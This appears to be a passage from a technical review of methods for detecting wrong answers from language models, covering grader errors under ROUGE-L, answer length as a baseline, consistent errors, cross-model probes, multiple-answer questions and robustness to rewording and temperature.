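For longer text, the benchmark scores individual claims. The models wrote biographies of 100 people in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese, and GPT-4 split the texts into claims and marked each as supported or not. GPT-4 was right 98% of the time on 97 English claims that people had also labelled, and 89% of the time in the other three languages.

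The best method here was claim-conditioned probability. For each word of a claim, an entailment program sorts the alternatives to which the model gave a high probability into those that keep the claim's meaning and those that contradict it. The score is the share of probability on the first group, multiplied over the words of the claim. The score for "born in 1950" would fall if "1951" was also likely, but not if the alternative was another way of writing 1950. The AUROC was 0.74 for Mistral's English biographies, 0.67 in Russian and 0.61 in Chinese, compared with 0.65, 0.59 and 0.51 for the product of the word probabilities. The AUPRC was 0.46 in English and 0.80 in Russian, but this comparison is misleading because unsupported claims, the positive class, made up 21% of the English claims and 59% of the Russian ones. The gain over chance was larger in English.

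### When the grader makes mistakes

Except for the T-REx statements, all these comparisons need someone or something to mark a model's output as right or wrong. Many papers on detecting false answers have used ROUGE-L, a formula that measures overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. With $P$ for that sequence's share of the model's answer and $R$ for its share of the reference,

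$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A common rule counts an answer as right if this score is at least 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of this rule failing. A model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a correct twelve-word sentence that ended in "1813". The reference was just "1813", so $P$ is 1/12, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.15, which counts as wrong. Another model said that a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5, which counts as right.

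An answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference scores $2/(n+1)$, so any such answer with six or more words fails, even if it is accurate.

The researchers generated answers to three question sets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then graded them with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini. With no worked examples in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on questions from Google searches was 7.8% according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to GPT-4o mini. On trivia, it was 29.0% and 64.8%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made the answers more like the references and narrowed the gap between the two grading methods. Mistral's accuracy on trivia was then 53.8% according to ROUGE-L and 69.7% according to GPT-4o mini.

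Grading errors don't necessarily invalidate a comparison of estimators. Let $A$ be an estimator's AUROC under perfect grading. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and $\beta$ the share marked wrong that are really right. Suppose that the errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. In a random pair of one answer marked right and one marked wrong, both marks are correct with probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$, and the better answer then has the higher score with probability $A$. Both marks are wrong with probability $\alpha\beta$, which turns $A$ into $1-A$. In all other pairs the two answers are really of the same kind, so the chance is one half. Together this gives

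$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 5% of the answers graded correct are actually wrong, and 5% of those graded wrong are actually correct, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.77. Every estimator's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same.

The ranking of estimators can change if grading errors are related to the confidence score, as they were with ROUGE-L. In Mistral's answers to the Google questions, the AUROC of perplexity, which ranks answers by their average word probability, was 0.852 under ROUGE-L and 0.584 under the model judge. The accuracy figures from the two graders imply that at least a third of the answers ROUGE-L marked wrong were right according to the judge. If those errors had been unrelated to perplexity, a true AUROC of 0.584 would have come out at 0.56 at most under ROUGE-L.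 The actual figure was 0.852, so perplexity was largely predicting ROUGE-L's mistakes.

Perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the starting figure, the drop is 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, the margin over chance is more informative, and it fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

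### Answer length as a baseline

The scores were linked to the grader's mistakes largely through answer length. ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong, so any score that rises or falls with length looks like a good detector of errors. The researchers tested this by using length as the score. The table gives AUROCs for prompts without worked examples, averaged over the three question sets. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states vary between sampled answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions the hidden states of an answer occupy.

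| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

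Under ROUGE-L, the answer's word count beat every real estimator in both models. The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. Four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on the Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

Semantic entropy fared best when the judge replaced ROUGE-L as the grader. It never came first under ROUGE-L, but under the judge it came first in both models without worked examples in the prompt, and in Mistral with them. In Llama with worked examples, it came a close second to perplexity (0.773 against 0.784). Under ROUGE-L, Eigenscore scored higher than semantic entropy in both models in the table, and eRank did so in Llama. Under the judge, both scored lower than semantic entropy in both models. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral, so much of its apparent skill came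 from length.

Perplexity's rank depends on the model. It ranked first or second for Llama under the judge, but was among the weakest methods for Mistral with or without worked examples. Because of this variation, a user can't assume that sequence probability is nearly as good as any other method for a particular model, even though it was on average in the two larger comparisons.

Some of the link between length and error is real, since answer length still had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.69 under the model judge. The researchers suggest that a model that has started a false answer adds detail to keep it coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Length is therefore a legitimate baseline and hard to beat by much. With worked examples in the prompt, semantic entropy was only about 0.02 better than the best statistic based on the lengths of the ten samples. Without them, it was 0.07 to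 0.08 better.

### How far to trust the model judge

The case against ROUGE-L depends on the judge being right. To check this, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers. Measured against their verdicts, the judge had a precision of 0.74 and ROUGE-L 0.40, and both had a recall of 0.96. (The paper's discussion describes ROUGE-L's precision as high, but its table and abstract contradict this.) The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. The sample therefore helps show which to trust when they disagree, but it greatly exaggerates how often either is wrong in general.

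To check GPT-4o's grading, Xia and colleagues had two people regrade 200 answers, 50 from each question set. The two people agreed on 93% of the answers, and GPT-4o matched 95% of the verdicts they agreed on. Errors at this rate barely affect an AUROC of 0.75, unless they favour one estimator. They would matter a great deal in a test of whether fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, because the grader's error rate is several times higher than 1%.

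Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic formula does not solve the problem. *The Illusion of Progress* compared five such formulas with the judge's labels, including BLEU, which counts matching phrases, and BERTScore, which compares texts by their internal representations. In tests without worked examples, ROUGE-L agreed best with the judge for both models when its full range of values was used. Much of the problem therefore comes from the fixed cutoff of 0.3, which marks long correct answers as wrong.

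The main results of the other comparisons don't depend on ROUGE-L. Xia and colleagues used a model judge and told the models to give only the answer, so answer length could vary little. Vashurin and colleagues graded open answers with AlignScore, a trained model that checks whether the reference follows from the answer, so extra words don't automatically lower the score. The T-REx statements needed no grader, so the probe's large lead there is not an artefact of grading, though it may be largely due to the easy falsehoods.

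However, neither of the two larger comparisons included answer length among its estimators, and stated confidence might not have outperformed it. Both Xia and colleagues and the ROUGE-L study used trivia and questions from Google searches. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60 on each of these. In the ROUGE-L study, the length of a single answer had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.73 under the model judge. The two studies used different models and prompts, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but counting the words in an answer takes almost no computation.

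## Experiments on repeated errors and on questions with several right answers

AUROC averages over all of a model's errors, so an estimator can score well and still miss nearly every error of one kind. Sampling agreement and semantic entropy are likely to miss wrong answers that a model gives every time. They are also likely to underrate right answers when a question has more than one. Several teams have measured the size of both problems.

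### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it under greedy decoding and then repeats it, in the same or other words, in all 15 samples. Any other wrong answer is an inconsistent error. They use the mutual-entailment rule of Kuhn and colleagues to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

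The number of consistent errors depends on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which raises the probability of a model's most likely answer. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two one-token answers. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples give the first answer about 21% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.99 and 0.01, and all 15 samples give the first answer about 83% of the time. Some of the errors counted as consistent would therefore count as inconsistent at a higher temperature or with more samples.

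The researchers counted consistent and inconsistent errors in five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

To find out which errors are harder to detect, Tan and colleagues built two matched datasets for each model and question collection. Both contained the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, but in one dataset all the errors were consistent and in the other all were inconsistent. Without equal sizes, a probe might do better on one kind of error just because it had more training examples. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

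| Estimator | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy falls below chance here almost by construction. The researchers computed it from ten samples at the same temperature of 0.5. If a model has repeated a wrong answer 15 times, it will usually repeat it ten more times, so the entropy is at or near 0, the best possible score. The right answers went through no such selection, and some of them vary. Suppose every consistent error has an entropy of exactly 0, as does a share $z$ of the right answers. A right answer can then tie with an error but never beat it, so

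$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} z \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Under this assumption, an AUROC of 0.46 means that 92% of the right answers were also perfectly consistent. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy on consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Values slightly above 0.5 are possible because a new set of samples occasionally includes a different answer.

The drop for the probe is more informative, because a probe uses no samples and the selection does not automatically lower its score. Hidden states evidently still contain some information about these errors, but less than about the others.

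Since an AUROC compares right answers with randomly drawn errors, its value for a mixture of errors is a weighted average. If a share $w$ of the errors are consistent,

$$\text{AUROC} = w \, A_{\text{consistent}} + (1 - w) \, A_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

With the table's figures for semantic entropy, this gives 0.80 if one fifth of the errors are consistent and 0.63 if three fifths are. So if a larger model makes fewer inconsistent errors but just as many consistent ones, semantic entropy can become a worse detector of errors even though the model is more accurate.

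### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat an error even though it has learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions and Google searches that a model consistently answered correctly in one greedy run and five sampled ones. They then opened the same questions differently, for example with a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. The models came from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and had 7 to 27 billion parameters.

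The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the next most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain by these thresholds.

That range isn't surprising in itself, because any imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side of a threshold. Comparing two openings provides better evidence that these errors are systematic. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of the high-probability errors found with either opening occurred with both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

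Instruction training made the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors were above 0.9. When Simhi and colleagues used the scores to filter out errors, sampling missed more of them than token probability or entropy did.

Sampling the same prompt more times would not expose such an error, but asking the plain question would, because the model answers it correctly. It is unclear how often such errors occur in ordinary use. One of the two openings contained spelling mistakes meant to provoke errors.

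### Later models and models that reason

The same weakness appears in later commercial models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, with 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. The two models had about the same overall accuracy, so gpt-4.1 was more confident without being more accurate.

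Ding also ran a smaller check on three Claude models from Anthropic, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time.

These rates may not carry over to open factual questions, for two reasons. First, part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions, and gpt-4.1-mini's on 35%. Second, some answer keys may be wrong. The key for one question is B, but gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D. If D is right, the grading counts a consistent right answer as a consistent error.

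Reasoning before answering makes errors rarer but more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ of a model's samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, that probability is

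$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Reasoning raised the average of $C$ for both models on all five sets of mathematics and exam questions. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the average rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

Overall, reasoning made agreement a slightly worse confidence score. On the four question sets other than the main mathematics one, the smaller model's agreement had an AUROC of 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Tan and colleagues saw something similar with larger models, where improvement removed the scattered errors and left the repeated ones.

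Consistency can also mislead people choosing between models. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across related prompts. More consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance.

### Asking a second model

Tan and colleagues propose reading the hidden states of another model. Their cross-model probe gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trains a probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores,

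$$s = (1 - \lambda) \, s_{\text{own}} + \lambda \, s_{\text{verifier}}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen on a separate validation set. With Qwen2.5 14B as the verifier, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on consistent SciQ errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

The idea depends on different models making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made one. The low overlap is probably due in part to size, since a model five times as large likely knows many of the facts that the smaller one lacks.

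Four verifiers judged Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions in a test that helps to separate the effects of size and family. Qwen2.5 7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on consistent errors.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

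The small verifiers are slightly worse judges than the answering model's own probe, but combining them with it gives better results than the probe alone. With the large verifiers, the answering model's hidden states hardly matter, and most of the gain comes from using a more capable judge. Choosing a verifier from a different model family helps by only about 0.01. A customer of a commercial service could therefore score its answers with a large open verifier, using only their text, if enough of those answers have been labelled to train the verifier's probe.

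Each check takes one pass through the verifier and requires no extra answers, whereas methods that compare samples from two models need 10 to 20. But the user has to run a second model, which may be much larger than the first, and needs labelled answers for training.

A second model is no help if both models learned the same mistake. Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions in the training data cause some consistent errors, and models from different companies train on much of the same text. Ding's data suggest that models can share many of their mistakes. On 15 of 46 GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and on 10 of those 15 they chose the same wrong option. They would match by chance 31% of the time, given how often each model chose each wrong letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option as gpt-4.1 on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong, and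 Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be due to chance. Models also match more easily when there are only three wrong options than they would on open questions.

People who can't read any model's hidden states can compare texts instead. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, replaced ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models. They define two kinds of uncertainty from the similarity of answers:

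$$\underbrace{1 - \text{sim}_{\text{self}}}_{\text{spread within the model}} + \underbrace{\text{sim}_{\text{self}} - \text{sim}_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{disagreement between models}} = 1 - \text{sim}_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $\text{sim}_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity among one model's answers, and $\text{sim}_{\text{cross}}$ is their average similarity to the other models' answers. The self-similarity cancels out of the total, so a model is not rated more confident for repeating itself. The five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from different developers. Over ten tasks, with the same number of samples, the total ranked answers better than the spread within one model did. Disagreement between models was best at separating right from wrong answers when one model's answers agreed with each other, which is also when it is most needed.

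Hamidieh and colleagues recommend that the other models have similar accuracy and come from different developers, because slightly altered copies of one model would simply agree with it. They also find that the method works best on tasks with a single correct answer. On other tasks, two models can disagree and both be right.

### Questions with several right answers

Sampling agreement has the same difficulty within a single model. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, illustrate this with two questions about headache drugs. A model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol correctly answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, so agreement is 0.9. Asked to name any over-the-counter headache drug, it is again right 18 times, but it answers acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, so agreement on acetaminophen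 falls to 0.3.

The MACE benchmark has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. They cover award winners, political offices, administrative regions, rivers, languages and types of number. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two years, and widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the rest of the question. Ten experts checked the underlying facts, because a right answer missing from the list of accepted answers would be marked wrong.

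The researchers tested 15 estimators on Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT models. They converted an entropy $H$ to a confidence score of $e^{-H}$. These are the accuracy and average confidence of Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, converted | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
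| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement goes from 3 points above the model's accuracy to 26 points below it. Stated confidence hardly changes, and its excess over accuracy shrinks from 47 to 31 points mainly because the model is right more often.

Agreement between repeated answers fell more in models that have learned more facts. When questions had six right answers instead of one, agreement was 15 points lower in Llama 3.1 70B but 6 points lower in the 8B version, and in GPT-4o it fell from 70% to 53%. A small model may have learned only one of six prize winners and give that name every time, while a large one alternates among several. P(True) checks a single answer, which doesn't involve this choice, and it fell less. In GPT-4o it rose from 64% to 70%.

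In practice, a user will ask a mixture of single-answer and multiple-answer questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, agreement had an AUROC of 0.802 on single-answer questions and 0.753 on a mixture of all four kinds. Semantic entropy fell from 0.789 to 0.725. These losses are moderate, although Wang and colleagues describe a collapse. The damage to calibration is more serious because the same agreement score corresponds to different accuracy on single-answer and multiple-answer questions, so no single recalibration function fits both.

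Their correction, semantic confidence aggregation, adds up the probabilities of all $N$ sampled answers instead of counting votes for one. It raised the AUROC on the mixture from 0.753 to 0.767, and on single-answer questions it did about as well as agreement. Grouping the answers by meaning proved unnecessary.

A short calculation suggests why the gain is so small. If every repetition counts in the sum and $p(s)$ is the probability of sampling the string $s$, the expected score is

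$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(s_j)\right] = N \sum_s p(s)^2$$

With 20 samples, a model that always writes the same string scores 20. A model that divides its probability evenly between two answers scores $20 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 10$, whether both answers are right or only one is. The correction still penalises a model for knowing two right answers, and the proof that scores based only on the answer distribution treat equal distributions alike also applies to it. The sum is also not a probability, and the researchers tested only how well it ranks answers.

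P(True) doesn't depend only on the answer distribution. With Qwen2.5 32B it had the best AUROC on the mixture, 0.770, compared with 0.738 for the proposed correction, but with Llama 3.1 70B its AUROC was only 0.667.

### What more samples buy

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of extra samples for three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Each sample from such a model includes a long chain of reasoning, so it takes much more computation than a short answer. The 17 tasks were mostly multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers compared three scores: agreement among the samples, the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, and the plain average of the two.

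| AUROC by number of samples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Science, agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Science, both | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities, agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities, both | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Combining both scores with two samples works better than using either score alone with eight, both on average and in 14 of the 17 tasks. When both scores are combined, going from two samples to eight adds only about 0.02, though it adds 0.04 in mathematics.

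Ties explain much of this pattern. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so all questions with matching samples get the same score. Stated confidence can still rank the questions within that group, which includes the repeated errors, but only if it carries some information. On law questions, where stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.59 even with eight samples, agreement from eight samples (0.668) beat agreement and stated confidence combined from two samples (0.654).

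A system can also use fewer samples by stopping once the answers reach a consensus. In a simulation on his data, Ding found that this cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate of the majority answer.

Better confidence scores don't necessarily lead to better answers. Althoubi used confidence scores to weight the votes among eight samples, in 280 combinations of method, model and question set. The weighted vote was not significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote in any combination. The two votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, because weights can't change the outcome when nearly all the samples agree.

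## Experiments that change the wording, the answer or the language

Most of the comparisons so far used one wording per question. Researchers who vary the wording often describe their results as "robustness", but the word covers three properties. An estimator may rank answers equally well across rewordings of the whole dataset. It may give a single fact the same score in every wording. It may also change its score when the meaning of the answer changes. An estimator can have the first property without the other two.

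### One fact in eight wordings

Mahaut and colleagues had a Mixtral model write ten paraphrases of each T-REx statement and each PopQA question. They kept a paraphrase only if a separate program found that it and the original entailed each other, which left about eight per item.

Their first test covered whole datasets. They built ten reworded versions of each dataset by drawing one paraphrase at random for every item, and did not retrain the probe or adapt the prompts. The AUPRC varied little between versions. It varied most for the probe that predicts from the question alone, with a standard deviation of up to 3 percentage points.

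The second test measured how much the probe's P(True) scores for each T-REx fact varied across its wordings. In every model, many facts got almost the same score in all their wordings, but for many others the standard deviation was large, up to 0.5 and in a few cases 0.7. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard deviation near 0.5 means that some wordings of a fact score close to 0 and others close to 1. A standard deviation of 0.7 is possible only if a fact has two wordings, one scored 0 and the other 1.

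A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 false statements, which always score 0.1, and 1,000 true ones. Of the true statements, 600 always score 0.9, while the other 400 score 0.9 in half their wordings and 0.1 in the other half. In any reworded version of the dataset, about 200 of those 400 score 0.1. The AUROC therefore stays at about 0.9, typically moving by only 0.005 between versions. But the score of each of the 400 unstable statements has a standard deviation of 0.4 across its wordings.

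The 0.9 matters to someone filtering a million statements, but a person who asks a single question sees only one of the two scores and can't tell that another wording would have given the opposite result. Scoring several paraphrases of the same statement would reveal the problem and would take a few extra runs of the model.

Imperfect paraphrases may explain some of the variation. For example, one paraphrase of the statement that Michie Mee is an actress by profession describes her as "an artist who acts for a living", which is not quite the same claim. Mahaut and colleagues ran the single-fact test only on the probe, so the test doesn't show whether the other estimators vary less.

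### When the answer changes

Xia and colleagues turned these ideas into three measures, none of which needs to know which answers are right. For question $i$, let $R_i$ be the scores of one answer under differently worded prompts. Then sample several answers to a single prompt and group them by meaning. Let $G_i$ be the scores in the largest group and $S_i$ those in the smallest. With SD for the standard deviation,

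$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}(R_i), \qquad \text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}(G_i)$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| D(G_i, S_i) - D(G_i, G_i) \big|$$

where $D(A,B)$ is the average absolute difference between a score from $A$ and a score from $B$.

Six of the ten answers about the king of Velmark named Harald II and one named Sven. Suppose an estimator gives three of the Harald answers 0.6, the other three 0.4, and the Sven answer 0.1. The standard deviation of the Harald scores is 0.1, so stability is 0.9. The Harald scores differ from the Sven score by 0.4 on average, and from one another by 0.1 (counting each score's comparison with itself). Sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the Sven answer had scored 0.9, because sensitivity measures how much a score moves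 but not whether it moves in the right direction.

These measures expose the simulated estimator described earlier, which gives every answer to a question the same score and still has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC follows from a short calculation. In the simulation, the chance $q$ of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and $q$ is also the score. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so their scores have density $2q$, while those of wrong answers have density $2(1-q)$. The share of wrong answers that score below $q$ is then $2q - q^2$, and

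$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2q\,(2q - q^2)\,dq = \tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

All of this ranking skill comes from comparing answers to different questions. The estimator gives any two answers to the same question the same score, so its sensitivity is 0.

For the real estimators, Xia and colleagues varied only the instruction, using ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and left the question itself alone. They counted a prompt only if it produced an answer equivalent to the one from the default prompt. That kept 88% of the prompts on TriviaQA but 64% on PopQA, and it removed the cases where a new instruction changed the answer. For stability and sensitivity they sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-4o grouped them by meaning. These are the averages over the models on TriviaQA:

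| Estimator | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Probe on the answer's last token | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Separate text classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Boosted probability | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
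| Attention Score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Hidden Score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Probe on the question's last token | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly every estimator is robust and stable, but most estimates barely change when the answer is different. The estimate from the probe on the question's last token cannot change, because the model computes that hidden state before it writes the answer. P(True), the probe on the answer and sequence likelihood all use the answer directly, and their estimates change most.

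Even when Xia and colleagues asked for stated confidence after the model had answered, its sensitivity was only 0.08. Stated probabilities for competing answers are also often inconsistent with each other. If a model is 95% sure that the king was Harald, for example, it should give Olaf at most 5%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports evidence of such incoherence and cites earlier work in which models' probabilities for mutually exclusive events added up to more than 1.

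A low sensitivity can also be an effect of scale. Platt scaling cut the sensitivity of sequence likelihood from 0.20 to 0.05 but preserved the order of the scores, so a user choosing between Harald and Olaf would pick the same king before and after scaling. High sensitivity alone is also weak evidence that an estimator is good. In the simulation, an estimator that randomly gave each answer a 0 or a 1 had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as sequence likelihood, and its randomness was revealed only by its stability of 0.72.

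The researchers also ran a more useful check, in which they graded the answers. They separated questions where the largest and smallest groups were both right or both wrong from questions where only one was right. An estimator that tracks correctness should react more strongly in the second case. From the first case to the second, sensitivity rose from 0.23 to 0.35 for P(True) and from 0.17 to 0.27 for the probe on the answer, but only from 0.18 to 0.20 for sequence likelihood and from 0.08 to 0.09 for stated confidence. So P(True) and the probe react to something related to correctness, while sequence likelihood reacts to almost any change.

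Confidence in some answers varied far more than the averages suggest. Qwen 14B correctly answered that oxidation occurs at the anode under all ten instructions, but its P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The stated confidence of Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model in a correct answer about titanium split the same way. Such cases are compatible with an average robustness of 0.99, which would result if 2% of the questions had the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, and the rest had none.

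In another case, a Llama model was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges. It stated a confidence of 1.00 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 in both "Concave lens" and "Concave". The formula gives a perfect sensitivity of 1 for this question. The probe on the answer gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave". Xia and colleagues suggest that the probe depends heavily on the last word, because it uses only the hidden state there.

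Stated confidence is less robust to changes in the request for confidence than to changes in the instruction for answering. The researchers tried seven versions of the confidence request, which asked for a "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", used scales from 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0% to 100%, or offered phrases such as "Highly Likely". Averaged over the four question sets, robustness was 0.986 when only the instruction for answering varied and 0.913 when the confidence request varied, so the typical spread in a score was about six times as large in the second case. A user who changes the confidence prompt should therefore recalibrate the scores.

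Xia and colleagues did not test sampling methods, so these results don't cover them. On the ten Velmark answers, agreement would have a sensitivity of 0.5 (0.6 for Harald minus 0.1 for Sven), and semantic entropy would have a sensitivity of 0. But agreement would also have a sensitivity of 0 for two different answers that appear equally often, because they get the same score.

### Right answers at higher temperatures

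Another kind of test leaves the words alone and makes sampling more random. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets that a model answered correctly at a temperature of 0. They raised the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 2.0 and sampled ten answers at each step. The "breaking temperature" $t_b$ is the first at which fewer than half the answers are right. The researchers combined it with $H$, the average entropy of the token probabilities in the original answer, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, their Factual Robustness Score is

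$$\text{FRS} = \frac{f + 1}{f + 2}, \qquad f = (1 - H)(t_b + 1) - \frac{H}{t_b + 1}$$

An answer with $H = 0.1$ that breaks at a temperature of 1 has $f = 1.75$ and a score of 0.73. Answers that never break get a score of 1.

Average scores ranged from 0.76 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.93 for Qwen2.5 14B, with GPT-4o mini at 0.92. An answer that breaks at 2.0 or below can score at most 0.8, so at least about two thirds of the Qwen model's answers must not have broken at any temperature tested. Numbers and places were the most durable answers, and names of people and groups the least. Fastowski and colleagues suspect that names are less durable because they take more tokens, each of which can go wrong.

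Initial entropy predicted the breaking temperature only loosely. The correlation was −0.48 on average for most of the models and −0.24 for GPT-4o mini. Token probabilities at a temperature of 0 are therefore a limited guide to how stable an answer is when a service samples at a higher temperature.

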